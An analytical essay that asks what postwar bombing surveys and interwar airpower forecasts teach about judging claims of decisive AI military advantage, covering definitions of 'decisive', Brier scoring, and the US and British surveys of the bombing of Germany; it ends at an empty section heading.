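# What retrospective assessments of decisive weapons teach about forecasting AI military advantage

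## What it means to call a weapon decisive

After several wars of the past century, governments commissioned large studies of whether a new weapon had decided the outcome. These retrospective assessments try to establish, after a campaign has ended, what a weapon did and how much it mattered. The best known is the United States Strategic Bombing Survey, which the War Department set up in November 1944 to examine the bombing of Germany and which later covered Japan as well. It was a chance to check the ambitious promises airmen had made about bombers before the war.

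Governments and AI companies are now acting on similar claims about artificial intelligence that nobody can check yet. In a January 2026 strategy memorandum, the US Department of War (2026), as the Department of Defense has called itself since late 2025, predicted that AI would "re-define the character of military affairs over the next decade" and called the change a race. *The Business of Military AI* (Ayoub 2026) put the Pentagon's recent spending on new technologies, including AI, at tens of billions of dollars. AI companies supply the models. According to *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry 2026), US Central Command used Anthropic's Claude model through a Palantir platform in the 2026 war with Iran.

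Retrospective assessments of past weapons are the best evidence available for judging forecasts of AI military advantage. They are hard to interpret, in good part because the meaning of "decisive" is unclear.

### Three readings of "decisive"

Someone who calls a weapon decisive could mean any of these:

1. The weapon was necessary. Without it, the side that won would not have won.
2. The weapon was sufficient. It would have won the war without help from the other forces.
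3. The weapon caused an earlier or cheaper victory. The same side would have won anyway, but later or with more dead.

An invented war shows how much the meanings of "decisive" can differ. Arden attacks Brell with a large army and a new missile that wrecks railway bridges, and Brell surrenders after 18 months. In this example, we also know how the war would have gone with only the army or only the missile, which nobody could know in a real war.

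| What Arden uses | Result | Length of war | Arden's dead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Army and missile | Brell surrenders | 18 months | 20,000 |
| Army alone | Brell surrenders | 36 months | 60,000 |
| Missile alone | Brell repairs its bridges and fights on | No end in sight | Few |

The missile was not necessary, since the army would have won without it, and it was not sufficient either. But it halved the length of the war and saved 40,000 of Arden's soldiers, so it was clearly decisive in the "earlier or cheaper" sense. An Ardenian missile officer who calls it decisive and an infantry general who denies it can both be right in different senses of the word, so their disagreement could last for decades.

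If one row changed so that the army alone would have bogged down at the border, the missile would be necessary but still not sufficient. Many other things would be necessary too, including the army and fuel for its trucks, so being necessary doesn't set the missile apart. Requiring a weapon to be sufficient is too strict, because hardly any weapon meets that test.

People often shift from one reading to another within a page. *Achieving victory*, in The Strategist, recounts that after the Second World War generals and admirals insisted that airpower alone could never be decisive. That claim denies that airpower was sufficient but does not address the other two readings. Phillip Meilinger, a retired US Air Force pilot with a doctorate in military history, immediately conceded that point in his defense of airpower, *A Short History of “Decisiveness”* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2010). He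 wrote that the word does not mean that one service wins by itself. Airpower has seldom won without surface forces, and he found it just as hard to name a recent campaign that armies or navies won without airpower.

That last remark is a claim about necessity, and it holds for armies as much as for air forces. Meilinger proposed an even looser test, which was to look at a campaign's objectives and work out what airpower did towards them. His list of decisive episodes runs from reconnaissance flights in 1914 to the invasion of Iraq in 2003, and includes the Berlin airlift of 1948. Most of them look important, but a planner cannot use a test this broad to choose between bombers and tanks. Meilinger's earlier review (2001) of Gentile's *How Effective Is Strategic Bombing?* (2001) had described the bombing of Germany as "a decisive factor" in the Allied victory. The word "a" leaves room for other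 decisive factors, which nobody would grant if they thought the bombers had won alone.

### Effects and effectiveness

Much of the evidence about decisive weapons concerns strategic bombing, which targets a country's capacity or will to fight, for instance its power stations and railways, rather than its troops in the field. The formal definition is bombing for "strategic effects", which ACOUP's *Collections* (2022), a historian's blog, calls a bit of a tautology. An attack's purpose makes it strategic, whatever the aircraft. In Vietnam, American fighter-bombers carried out the strategic attacks on the North, while the huge B-52s mostly supported ground troops in the South.

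Gentile, a historian and at the time a serving US Army officer, explains why this sort of bombing is harder to judge than an infantry attack. An infantry commander usually attacks a unit like his own and can judge the result by the ground he gained and the losses on each side. A bomber crew spends a few minutes far above its target, and the effect of destroying that target depends on how the rest of the enemy's economy copes. Airmen had no training in assessing this, which is one reason they turned to economists and industrialists.

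In their volume of the U.S. Air Force's *Gulf War Air Power Survey* (1993), Barry Watts and Thomas Keaney divided the assessment of an attack into two causal links. The first runs from the attack to its effects, meaning direct results such as whether the bombs hit and what they broke. The second runs from those effects to the purpose of the war, and effectiveness is how far the effects served that purpose. If every bomb misses, the inquiry can stop at the first link, but if the bombs hit, the harder question of whether the damage served the war's purpose remains.

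In their thought experiment, a 2,000-pound bomb lands in the lap of Saddam Hussein, Iraq's ruler during that war, and kills him. The immediate effect is perfect. But if a successor with the same aims takes over at once, Iraq's army stays where it is. If Saddam's death makes him a martyr, his soldiers may fight harder, and the attackers may lose more people than if the bomb had missed.

Even accurate counts therefore do not settle whether a weapon was decisive. Watts and Keaney give two counts from a single air campaign. The two sides lost about the same number of aircraft to enemy action, but one side carried out more than 42,000 strikes on ground targets and the other is known to have attempted two. The first count wrongly suggests that the air war was a draw, and the second shows who controlled the air but not what the strikes achieved.

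A weapon's effects are often in doubt too. Bomb damage assessment, the estimate of what a strike destroyed, is usually made during the war and can overstate or understate the damage. A bomb may flatten a factory building but leave the machine tools inside usable. A penetrating bomb may wreck the inside of a concrete shelter but leave only a small hole in the roof, so an analyst working from a photograph reports slight damage.

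AI adds at least one more link to the front of the chain. Software that sorts intelligence or ranks targets has to change which strikes people make, or how fast they make them, before there is any damage to assess. It is a little worrying that the Department of War memorandum, as quoted in GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*, tells officials to treat "cycle time and adoption rates as decisive variables". Those figures track how quickly soldiers receive software and how many of them use it, so an army could do well on both without fighting any better.

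### What would have happened otherwise

Each reading of "decisive" contains a counterfactual, a claim about what would have happened had one thing been different. Showing that Arden's missile was necessary, or that it brought victory sooner, requires knowing the "army alone" row of the table, and showing that it was sufficient requires the "missile alone" row. We can't observe either row in a real war, because only the top row happens.

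Medical researchers get around this by withholding a drug from a control group of similar patients, who show roughly what would have happened to the treated patients without it. A war happens only once, so nobody can observe how it would have gone without a particular weapon. Researchers can compare bombed towns with towns that were left alone, which is a decent way to learn how bombing affected factory output or morale. The comparison is much less useful for learning whether bombing caused a surrender, because one government decides for all the towns.

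Comparing wars is also possible, but there are few to compare and they differ in almost every way. Soldiers, too, have few wars to learn from. The military historian Michael Howard, whom the U.S. Air Force survey quotes, likened a professional soldier to a surgeon who practises on dummies all his life for one real operation.

A subtler problem is that "without the missile" can describe more than one alternative. Suppose the money Arden spent on the missile would have bought ten more divisions instead, and the bigger army would have won in 15 months. The missile then shortened the war by a year and a half compared with the army Arden actually had, but lengthened it by three months compared with the bigger army. A finance ministry should care most about the second comparison.

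To say that a weapon mattered is to make a claim about how things would have gone without it. Some historians would rather avoid such claims. Gentile reports that Richard Kohn, who sat on the Gulf War survey's review committee, warned its staff that "what if" questions would be very hard to answer and doubted that the staff could assess events that did not happen. His warning is reasonable, but taken strictly it would stop anyone from ever saying that a weapon mattered. It is more workable to accept that evidence can make a counterfactual more or less likely. For example, records of how much fuel the loser had left, or minutes of the meeting where its leaders chose to surrender, can help assessors estimate how long it could have held out. The result is a probability with reasons attached, and assessors get into trouble when they present it as a finding of fact.

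Meilinger agreed with Gentile that measuring the effectiveness of strategic air attack is a problem that "defies easy solution", though he disagreed with nearly everything else in Gentile's book and thought it poorly reasoned and highly parochial.

### How to score a forecast

Unlike a retrospective assessment, a forecast is made before the outcome is known. "AI will probably be decisive in the next major war" commits the speaker to very little, since "probably" could mean anything from 55 to 95 percent. A probability forecast replaces "probably" with a number between 0 and 1, which can be scored.

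Weather forecasters worked this out early. In 1950 Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau complained that the usual ways of grading forecasts tempted people to play the system, so that they forecast whatever would score well instead of what they expected. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, proposed a score to remove the temptation. In the form most people use today, it is

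(p − o)²

where p is the stated probability and o is the outcome, 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better. A forecast of 0.8 for an event that does not happen scores 0.64. If the event does happen, the same forecast scores 0.04. Someone who says 0.5 every time gets 0.25 whatever happens. For a set of forecasts, take the average. (Brier's own version adds up the squared gaps for both "rain" and "no rain", so his figures are exactly double.)

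The score rewards honesty, and a little algebra shows why. Suppose a forecaster really believes the chance is q but announces p. The score they should expect is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The last term does not depend on what forecasters announce. The first is zero when p equals q and positive otherwise, so they minimize their expected score by announcing the probability they believe. A forecaster who believes 0.6 and announces 0.6 has an expected score of 0.24. One who believes 0.6 but announces 0.9, perhaps because confident forecasters are more likely to be invited back, has an expected score of 0.33.

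Calibration is a separate check on the same numbers. A forecaster is well calibrated if about 70 percent of the events they put at 70 percent happen, and likewise for the other probabilities they use. Brier published the record for 85 real forecasts of rain. It rained half the time when the forecasters gave a chance of 80 percent or more, and 7 percent of the time when they gave less than 20 percent. The forecasters had some skill, but they were far too confident when they expected rain.

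A forecaster can be perfectly calibrated and still be useless, however, like someone who gives a 0.3 chance of rain every morning in a place where it rains on three days in ten. A useful forecaster has to score better than that. In Brier's example of ten forecasts, with rain on three occasions, the constant 0.3 has an average score of 0.21, and the actual forecasts have a better average of 0.095. For weapons, the equivalent of the constant 0.3 would be the share of much-heralded new weapons that turned out to be decisive, and that share depends on which reading of "decisive" is used.

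A single score is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill. Events with a true probability of 0.8 fail to happen one time in five, and a forecaster who correctly gave that probability receives a Brier score of 0.64 each time. A weather forecaster can build up a record in a few months, but a forecaster of wars may wait years for a single outcome.

The outcome, o, has to be 0 or 1. Merrill McPeak, a former chief of staff of the US Air Force, observed in *Reduced to Essentials, the Doctrine Debate…* that armed conflict seldom has a binary result and usually ends somewhere between victory and defeat. Someone still has to decide which value to assign, which forecasters call resolving the question. The decision is fair only if they fix the criteria in advance.

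Suppose an Ardenian analyst had said before the war with Brell that the missile had a 0.8 chance of being decisive. If the judges take "decisive" to mean necessary, o is 0 and the forecast scores 0.64. If they take it to mean a cause of an earlier victory or one with smaller losses, o is 1 and the same forecast gets a much better score of 0.04. Under either meaning, the judges need the "army alone" row, which they would have to estimate in a real war. They could avoid the estimate by judging an observable outcome, such as whether Brell surrenders within two years, but a surrender would make o equal 1 without showing whether the missile contributed to it.

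## Forecasts between the wars that bombers would decide the next war

Between 1918 and 1939, airmen and officials in several countries predicted that bombers would decide the next great war. Many explained step by step how this would happen, and the Second World War tested most of those steps.

Forecasters between the wars had little evidence to work from. German airships and bombers killed 1,413 people in Britain during the First World War, according to the official statistics in *Air raid casualties in the First World War* (2015), a post on the British government's history blog. In the worst raid, on 13 June 1917, 20 bombers killed 162 people in London, 18 of them children at a school in Poplar. Several writers concluded from such raids that a sudden air attack could knock Britain out of a war within days or weeks. The historian Brett Holman's thesis *The Next War in the Air* (2009) describes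 how this theory of the "knock-out blow" became a consensus in the 1920s and close to an orthodoxy in the 1930s.

### Douhet's argument

The boldest version came from Giulio Douhet, an Italian artillery officer who had commanded one of his army's first air units and gone to prison for criticizing its leaders. He began his argument in *The Command of the Air* (1921; English edition 2019) with trench warfare. In his example, attackers need a minute to reach a soldier who is behind barbed wire and never misses. If he fires one shot a minute, two attackers are enough for one to get through, but if he fires 30, it takes 31. Douhet argued that better guns therefore favor the defender, and that this was why the First World War had been so long and exhausting.

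He thought this logic did not apply to aircraft, which could fly in any direction without interference from the ground. Even the strongest army in the Alps could not keep bombers away from Italy's cities. The only real protection was to destroy the enemy's aircraft, preferably on the ground. The side that did so would have "command of the air" and could attack cities with explosives, fire and poison gas. The people being bombed would then make their government sue for peace, without an invasion. If this is right, the advantage lies with whoever strikes first, and a country should put its money into an independent force of bombers.

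Douhet claimed that bombers would be sufficient for victory, the strictest of the three meanings of "decisive". In *False Gospel for Airpower Strategy?*, Pixley (2005) counted six appeals to "mathematical certainty" in Douhet's book. A forecaster who claims certainty assigns a probability of 1, and if the event doesn't happen, the forecast gets a Brier score of 1, the worst possible.

Several steps in Douhet's argument failed. Britain's fighters defeated the German bombers in 1940, when, according to the American strategist Bernard Brodie, the Germans were following Douhet's precepts quite literally. Richard Kohn and Joseph Harahan listed other errors in their 1983 introduction to his book. Douhet greatly overestimated what a ton of bombs could destroy, and he said almost nothing about which targets to choose. As late as 1929, he still wrote that armies would stay stuck in trenches, when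 German officers were already working on the fast armored warfare that overran France in 1940.

In Douhet's defense, the war never tested his theory under the conditions he assumed, because the two sides did not use poison gas on cities. But he had predicted that they would, and he was wrong. Pixley also pointed out that Douhet wrote for Italy and that his favorite example of a country his theory did not fit was the United States. American airmen circulated his work anyway.

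### British forecasts of the dead

British officials needed casualty estimates to plan hospital beds. In *The Expected Attack* (1950), Richard Titmuss, the official historian of Britain's wartime social services, described how they made them. During the First World War, about 300 tons of German bombs had caused 4,820 casualties, or 16 per ton. In London, night raids had caused 52 casualties per ton and the two daytime raids 121. In 1924 the Air Staff settled on 50 casualties per ton for crowded cities and assumed that a third of them would die.

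Tonnage estimates kept rising. In 1922 Lord Balfour had feared 75 tons a day on London. By 1937 the Air Staff expected 644 tons a day, and by 1939 the figure was 700, with perhaps 3,500 tons on the first day. Officials multiplied each new figure by 50 to estimate casualties. According to Titmuss's next chapter, *The Expected Consequences*, by 1937 most senior civil officials no longer knew where the 50 came from. That year a government committee assumed that 60 days of bombing might kill 600,000 people and injure 1.2 million.

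Forecasts of panic were just as gloomy. A group of London psychiatrists suggested that mental casualties might outnumber physical ones by three to one, which on the government's figures meant 3 to 4 million cases in six months. London's police commissioner asked for 17,000 soldiers to control the expected flight from the city. Titmuss went through thousands of government papers and found almost no sign that the fear of collapsing morale was based on more than instinct.

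Most of the figures for what happened come from Titmuss's *Arithmetic of Stress*. The number of beds needed comes from a 1941 letter by Winston Churchill, which Biddle (2002) quotes in *Rhetoric and Reality in Air Warfare*.

| | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths from bombing | 600,000 in 60 days | About 60,000 in the whole war |
| Casualties per ton of bombs | 50 to 72 | 15 to 20 in large cities, 1940–41 |
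| Bombs on London | About 10,000 tons in the first fortnight | Less than that from piloted aircraft in the whole war |
| Hospital beds for casualties | 1 million to 2.8 million | Never more than 6,000 in use |
| Houses destroyed or beyond repair | At least 500,000 in the first year | 222,000 in the whole war |

According to *The expected holocaust* (2008), a post on Holman's blog Airminded, the forecast of deaths was about ten times too high, and the forecast of how quickly people would die was even further off. On the most pessimistic official assumptions, the expected attack would have been about 100 times as intense as the worst month of the real bombing.

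The 1937 forecast overestimated deaths mostly because its figure of 50 casualties per ton of bombs must have been too high. At that rate, its 1.8 million casualties implied 36,000 tons of bombs. The Germans dropped about twice that on the United Kingdom during the war, 71,000 tons, but killed a tenth as many people as forecast. The figure of 50 came from 18 raids on a city with few shelters and no evacuation plan. By 1940 the government had moved many people out of the cities and given others shelters. Planners had feared an attack on the first day of the war, but it came later. Many bombs also missed the cities. The national figure for the whole of the First World War, 16 casualties per ton, would have been about right for the large cities of 1940, though partly by luck.

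Forecasters did, however, underestimate how many houses each ton of bombs would damage. One ton dropped on a large city typically affected 115 houses and left 80 people homeless temporarily and another 35 permanently. Officials had spent years planning for deaths but had hardly considered homelessness, and its scale surprised them.

The planners' job was to prepare for the worst, and the experts who made the estimates knew how speculative they were. But departments dropped the experts' caveats as they passed the numbers on, and came to expect what the experts had thought only possible. This affected policy. Churchill complained in 1941 that the exaggerated picture had "played a definite part in the desertion of Czecho-Slovakia" in 1938.

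Another British forecast received more credit than it deserved. In June 1940 the scientists J. D. Bernal and F. Garwood predicted the damage and casualties from a raid by 500 bombers on a typical town, using Coventry as their example. After the Germans bombed Coventry that November, a government publication reported that the results had "exactly confirmed" the forecast. Titmuss found that the Germans had sent 330 bombers and dropped half the bombs the scientists had assumed. The forecast was conditional on a raid of the size they assumed, which never took place, so nobody could score it as it stood. If half the bombs did all the predicted damage, the scientists had underestimated the damage per bomb by about half.

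### The American plan

During the 1930s, instructors at the Air Corps Tactical School, the intellectual center of the US Army's air arm, taught that a modern economy is an "industrial web" in which a few key industries hold up all the rest. American airmen hoped to win by bombing those industries, depriving the enemy of the means to fight and eventually the will. One instructor, Kenneth Walker, taught that a well-planned air attack "cannot be stopped" (Trimble 2018, *Air Force Strategic Bombing and Its Counterpoints*).

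In the summer of 1941 the army's air planners turned this theory into a plan for defeating Germany, known as AWPD-1. Haywood Hansell, a former instructor at the school and the subject of Griffith's *The Quest*, helped to write it. The text, which survives as *Victory Plan (Part B)*, contains a list of 154 targets:

- 50 electric power stations
- 47 points on the railways and canals
- 27 synthetic oil plants
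- 30 aircraft, aluminum and magnesium factories

To work out how many bombers they needed, the planners first estimated from practice bombing at 20,000 feet that one bomb had a 1.2 percent chance of hitting a target 100 feet square. To be 90 percent sure of at least one hit, they allowed 220 bombs (the exact answer is nearer 190). As a precaution they counted only one bomb per aircraft, so each target needed 220 aircraft, or about six missions by a group that sent out 36 at a time.

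The planners expected aiming errors to be 2.25 times as large in combat. Errors that much larger in both length and width would spread the bombs over about five times the area, so each target needed five times as many missions, or 30, and the 154 targets needed 4,620. A group could fly eight missions a month, and the planners counted on suitable weather over Germany for only six months a year, so each group could fly 48 missions a year. After rounding up for each type of target, they calculated that they needed 98 groups with 6,860 bombers. Reserves, fighters, transports and a huge fleet of trainers brought the total to 63,467 aircraft.

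The planners' forecast was much better than Douhet's. They showed their working, so a reader can see that the factor of 2.25 came from just 15 British attacks on a single target. They also admitted that bombing civilians too early might stiffen resistance, and that nobody had yet shown that bombers could hold off fighters by day. Yet they proposed building 13 escort fighters for testing and still concluded that deep daylight raids were feasible. They thought that destroying the power stations and crippling oil and transport would "in all probability" cause Germany's collapse, and that a land invasion might not be necessary.

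AWPD-1's timetable called for a full offensive from April 1944 and the destruction of every target by September, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Prescient Planners of AWPD-1*. Germany fought until May 1945, by which time Allied armies had overrun most of the country. Later surveys examined how much the bombing had damaged the German economy.

German fighters were the most immediate problem. Ira Eaker, who commanded the American bombers in England, expected to lose 5 percent of them or fewer on missions into Germany. In October 1943 the defenders shot down or damaged 198 of the 291 bombers sent to Schweinfurt, a ball-bearing center. Even at a 5 percent loss rate per mission, only about one crew in five would complete 30 missions. Britain's Bomber Command faced similar odds in early 1943, when 17 percent of crews could expect to finish a tour of that length.

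### The Butt Report

AWPD-1's planners assumed that even in combat half the bombs would land within about 500 feet of the aiming point, measured along the bomber's path. In August 1941, while they were writing the plan, British officials received the first rigorous evidence of where bombs were landing.

Until then Bomber Command had relied on crews' own reports. The RAF had begun to fit bombers with cameras that took a picture as the bombs dropped. Churchill's scientific adviser, Lord Cherwell, asked a civil servant, David Bensusan-Butt, to compare 633 of these photographs, taken on night raids in June and July 1941, with the crews' claims. Of the aircraft whose crews reported attacking their target, only one in three had come within five miles of it. The figure was two in three over French ports but one in ten over the smoky industrial Ruhr. It was two in five under a full moon and one in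 fifteen under a new moon.

Five miles was a generous test, since a circle of that radius covers nearly 80 square miles. Many crews never reported an attack, and Biddle estimates that about one in five of all crews bombed within five miles of the target. Sir Richard Peirse, the head of Bomber Command, refused to believe the finding because accuracy that poor could not have caused the damage he thought his bombers had done, but his idea of the damage came largely from the pilots whose accuracy was in question.

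The RAF's chief, Sir Charles Portal, responded by asking for 4,000 heavy bombers, arguing that he could win the war with them in six months. Churchill replied that the most anyone could say of Bomber Command was that it would be "a heavy and I trust a seriously increasing annoyance". In May 1942 John Singleton, a judge whom the cabinet had asked to weigh the arguments, doubted that Germany could withstand 12 to 18 months of growing bombardment if the Soviet Union held out on land. The Soviet Union did hold out, but Germany fought on for three more years.

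### What the forecasters missed and what they got right

The most serious omission was the enemy's ability to respond. In 1937 the writer Frank Morison calculated that bombers sighted at Beachy Head, on the south coast, would be over central London 13 minutes later unless fighters drove them off, and he gave fighters little chance. Within a few years Beachy Head had a radar station. The political scientist Barry Posen, whose account *'Despised and Neglected'?* disputes in part, dates Britain's work on radar to 1934 and its priority for fighters to 1937, so Britain was developing the means to stop bombers while forecasters were warning that nothing could. Official forecasters did make some allowance for defenses and bad weather, and cut their estimate of German bomb tonnage accordingly. Few of them allowed for how people under attack would adapt. Londoners slept in shelters and Underground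 stations, the Germans scattered and hid their aircraft factories, and British builders carried out more than 10 million repairs to damaged houses.

Some evidence against these forecasts was available before 1939. Biddle found that British and American airmen ran exercises under rules that favored bombers, and dismissed evidence from the Spanish Civil War because it was not a war between major powers. Both air forces wanted independence from the army and navy, and their claims about bombing were the best argument for that independence.

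The forecasters did better at predicting the scale of the war. Douhet was right that the next war would be total, that it would involve civilians, and that winning control of the air would come first. AWPD-1 called for more than 63,000 aircraft when the army had ordered only about 300 heavy bombers for 1941. Even that was too few, and the Army Air Forces had bought more than 231,000 aircraft by the end of the war. AWPD-1 also judged a land invasion of Germany itself improbable within three years, and Allied troops first crossed the German border in September 1944, almost exactly three years later.

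### Holman's comparison with the singularity

Holman's 2013 Airminded post, *Douhet and the Singularity*, compares the airpower prophets with people who expect a technological singularity, a point at which accelerating progress, especially in AI, changes society beyond recognition. It starts from what the scholar Thomas Hippler calls Douhet's "ahistorical historicism". Douhet declared that everything had changed and the past could teach nothing, and then predicted the whole future from a trend that had only just begun. The paradox grew worse with time, because the First World War was the only large example of bombing the prophets had, and they kept returning to it while insisting that the next war would be nothing like it. Morison devoted three quarters of his 1937 book to raids from 20 years earlier.

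Holman sees the same habit in Ray Kurzweil, the American inventor who popularized the singularity. Kurzweil extrapolates from past trends, such as faster processors and longer lifespans, to a future of uploaded minds and immortality unlike anything in the past. Holman concludes that if the past is any guide, the singularity's believers are "just as likely to be right" as the airmen were.

Holman's comparison identifies a real weakness, but the conclusion of his short blog post goes further than its evidence. He compares believers in AI with one group of prophets, chosen because their reasoning looks similar and already known to have been largely wrong. Other extrapolations of the period, such as AWPD-1's estimate of aircraft numbers, were too cautious. Kurzweil also had decades of measurements of computing power, whereas the Air Staff based its estimate of 50 casualties per ton of bombs on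 a handful of raids. Judgments of Douhet also depend on when they were made. Brodie, writing in 1953 with atomic bombs in mind, thought Douhet's ideas were more valid than they had been in Douhet's lifetime.

Holman was also writing about the singularity in general and did not examine any forecast of what AI would do in a war. His parallel applies best to forecasts that jump from what a system can do to how an enemy will react, as the airmen did when they predicted from the tonnage of bombs that an enemy would surrender.

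## Two surveys of the bombing of Germany

The United States Strategic Bombing Survey (USSBS) was checking the airmen's claims while bombers were still attacking German cities, and the British Bombing Survey Unit (BBSU) followed in June 1945. The two teams studied the same campaign, used many of the same documents and questioned some of the same prisoners, but some of their estimates differ by a factor of two.

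### How the Americans worked

The USSBS had places for 300 civilians, 350 officers and 500 enlisted men. Its chairman was Franklin D'Olier, an insurance executive, and its directors included the economist John Kenneth Galbraith and the psychologist Rensis Likert. The Army Air Forces had wanted the study, but most of the people in charge were outsiders. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Long Arm of the US Strategic Bombing Survey*, the organizers wanted people who knew nothing about airpower, so they recruited financiers and professors. D'Olier wanted them to find facts without "any preconceived theories or dogmas".

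Survey teams followed close behind the Allied armies to reach German records before they disappeared, and four members died in the process. According to the summary report in the US Strategic Bombing Survey's *The United States Strategic Bombing Surveys* (1945), the teams found papers in vaults, barns and caves, once in a hen house and twice in coffins. They inspected several hundred factories, cities and areas. ibiblio's *United States Strategic Bombing Survey Reports* lists more than 200 numbered studies of Europe, including separate ones on the Leuna oil plant, the Volkswagen works and a railway viaduct at Bielefeld.

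At a typical plant, investigators compared production records with the dates of raids and then questioned the managers. This could reveal things that no photograph would show. The German government had required steel producers to record the causes of lost output, and according to these records, air raid alerts reduced steel output more in 1943 than damage from the raids did.

The most useful witness was Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister from early 1942. He knew more about German production than anyone else alive, but was also a prisoner with good reason to please his captors. He told interrogators he had warned Hitler that more attacks like those on Hamburg in the summer of 1943 might end the war quickly. Webster and Frankland (1961) point out in the British official history, *The Strategic Air Offensive Against Germany 1939-1945*, that he later qualified this view because Hamburg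 had recovered so fast. Speer also said that American bombing had done more damage than British bombing. The historian Robert Ehlers, in *Bombers, 'Butchers,' and Britain's Bête Noire*, a defense of the RAF's Bomber Command, suspects he was telling the Americans what they wanted to hear.

Speer could say little about ordinary Germans' morale, so the US Strategic Bombing Survey asked them. In June and July 1945 its interviewers spoke to 3,711 civilians in 34 communities, which had received anywhere from no bombs to almost 50,000 tons. *The Effects of Strategic Bombing on German Morale* (1947) reports that people in bombed towns were more fearful, more tired of the war and more willing to surrender than people in unbombed towns. But the largest drop in morale was between towns with no bombing and towns with a little. Morale in the most heavily bombed towns was no worse than in towns of the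 same size that had received far fewer bombs. The investigators concluded that the Allies would have lowered the morale of more Germans by spreading lighter raids as widely as possible.

Comparing towns is sensible, but the investigators partly recognized a flaw in this comparison. People with poor morale tended to leave heavily bombed cities after the first raids, so those who stayed were probably more stoical. That would make heavy bombing look less damaging to morale than it was. The interviews also took place after Germany's defeat, in the American, British and French occupation zones, where few people had a reason to express faith in Hitler.

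Low morale did not stop the war economy. Workers became somewhat less productive, but most kept turning up, partly out of habit and partly because they feared the police. In 1944 the Gestapo arrested about one German adult in 1,200 for a political or religious offense. Bombing greatly lowered morale but was not very effective at making Germany surrender.

### What the bombs hit

Allied aircraft dropped almost 2.7 million tons of bombs in the European war, and the American and British air forces each lost about 79,000 men. The surveyors estimated that the bombing killed at least 305,000 people in Germany and made 7.5 million homeless. Most of the bombs missed their targets, so tonnage is a poor guide to the military results.

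The American air force defined the target area as a circle with a radius of 1,000 feet around each aiming point. The US Strategic Bombing Survey found that only about 20 percent of the bombs aimed at precision targets fell inside it, although the figure reached 70 percent in February 1945. Clouds and smoke hid targets, and bombers had to fly in formation to defend themselves, which spread their bombs widely.

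If errors to the left and right followed the same bell curve as errors along the bomber's path, the accuracy that American planners assumed in AWPD-1 would have put about 60 percent of the bombs inside the circle, three times the actual share.

The tripling of German weapons output under Speer was the hardest fact for believers in bombing to explain. The surveyors argued that Germany had been "undermobilized". Hitler had planned for short wars, and until his army's defeat outside Moscow in the winter of 1941–42 he saw no need to put the whole economy on a war footing. Much of German industry worked a single shift, and few women took factory jobs. Because of this slack, managers could replace wrecked machines with idle ones and send workers to clear rubble without losing much essential production.

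British raids on cities before the autumn of 1944 had little effect on war production as a whole. In ten cities that the surveyors studied closely, output fell moderately after a raid and recovered within a few weeks. Many factories stood on the edges of cities, where few bombs fell.

American attempts to find a single vital industry went no better at first. About half of Germany's ball bearings came from around Schweinfurt, and after the first big raid, production there fell to 35 percent of its earlier level in September 1943. But after heavy losses in the second raid, in October, the Americans stayed away for four months. The Germans used up their stocks, redesigned equipment to need fewer bearings and moved machines elsewhere. The surveyors found no evidence that the raids measurably affected essential war production, so the theory of the industrial web failed at least for ball bearings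 with the bombers available in 1943.

The attack on oil succeeded mainly because the bombers kept returning to the same plants. They first hit Leuna, the largest synthetic oil plant, on 12 May 1944. Several thousand workers had it partly running in about ten days, and the bombers hit it again on 28 May. Repairs and raids continued for almost a year. The bombers attacked Leuna 22 times in all and dropped 18,328 tons of bombs, and its output from the first raid to the end of the war averaged 9 percent of capacity.

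The table gives the surveyors' figures for the collapse of oil and transport, and for the steel industry, which depended on transport.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic oil plants, tons a month | 316,000 (before the May 1944 attacks) | 17,000 (September 1944) |
| Aviation gasoline from those plants, tons a month | 175,000 (April 1944) | 5,000 (September 1944) |
| Railway cars loaded per week | 900,000 (August 1944) | 214,000 (early March 1945) |
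| Steel from Germany and occupied countries, tons a month | 2.57 million (July 1944) | 1 million (December 1944) |

These losses hurt the German army directly. Its fuel reserves were too small for the Ardennes offensive of December 1944, and many tank units ran out when they failed to capture Allied stocks. Early in 1945 the Germans gathered 1,200 tanks on the Vistula to stop the Soviet army. The Soviets overran them because the tanks had no gasoline.

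Allied ground advances also contributed to the collapse. The loss of territory accounted for about 490,000 tons of the monthly fall in steel output, or nearly a third. In August 1944 Soviet troops took the Romanian oil fields, one of Germany's largest sources of natural crude, ending deliveries that bombing had already reduced.

The surveyors also thought the Allies had been wrong to drop AWPD-1's proposal to bomb power stations. Allied planners had dropped it partly because they believed Germany could switch electricity between regions. The surveyors concluded that this belief was wrong and that German officials had worried constantly about their power supply. Destroying 45 large plants would have removed almost 40 percent of generating capacity. The surveyors had good evidence that electricity was short, but their claim that attacks would have seriously affected war production was a forecast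 about a campaign that never happened. Nobody can say whether the bombers would have had to return as often as they did to Leuna.

### "Decisive in the war in Western Europe"

The US Strategic Bombing Survey concluded that "Allied air power was decisive in the war in Western Europe." The same summary report also uses "decisive" in other ways, for the second air battle over Schweinfurt, which the Americans lost, and for the attack on transport, which it calls the decisive blow to the German economy. It says the steel shortage was not decisive but might have become so if the war had lasted longer.

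The verdict cannot mean that bombing was enough to win the war. The overall Allied plan was to invade in 1944 and win on the ground, with air attacks preparing the way, so no one tested whether bombers could have won alone, as some airmen had hoped.

The summary best supports its claim that control of the air was necessary for the invasion. German generals responsible for air operations in France said that they had only 80 operational aircraft there on D-Day. An Allied landing under attack from a strong German air force could easily have failed. Even here, the surveyors asserted what would have happened without control of the air but did not work it out. The evidence also bears more on the value of beating German fighters than on the value of bombing factories.

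The US Strategic Bombing Survey's *Aircraft Division Industry Report* (1947) supports the "earlier or cheaper" reading. According to the report, attacks on the aircraft industry probably shortened the war by some months. It also describes the whole survey as a study of how bombing helped in "hastening the German defeat", a phrase that assumes Germany would have lost anyway.

The German economy collapsed late in the war, which limits how many months bombing could have taken off it. Total German output held up well through November 1944 and fell sharply only from December, when Allied troops were already on German soil. The summary admits that the full effects of the collapse had not reached the German front lines when Allied troops overran them. Oil is the main exception, since the shortage was already hampering German tanks in the summer of 1944.

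The verdict has two other limits. It covers all Allied air power, including patrol planes that hunted submarines and fighters that attacked trains, not just strategic bombing. It also applies only to Western Europe. Most of the German army was fighting the Soviet Union, and the surveyors could not visit targets in territory under Soviet control.

### The missing aircraft

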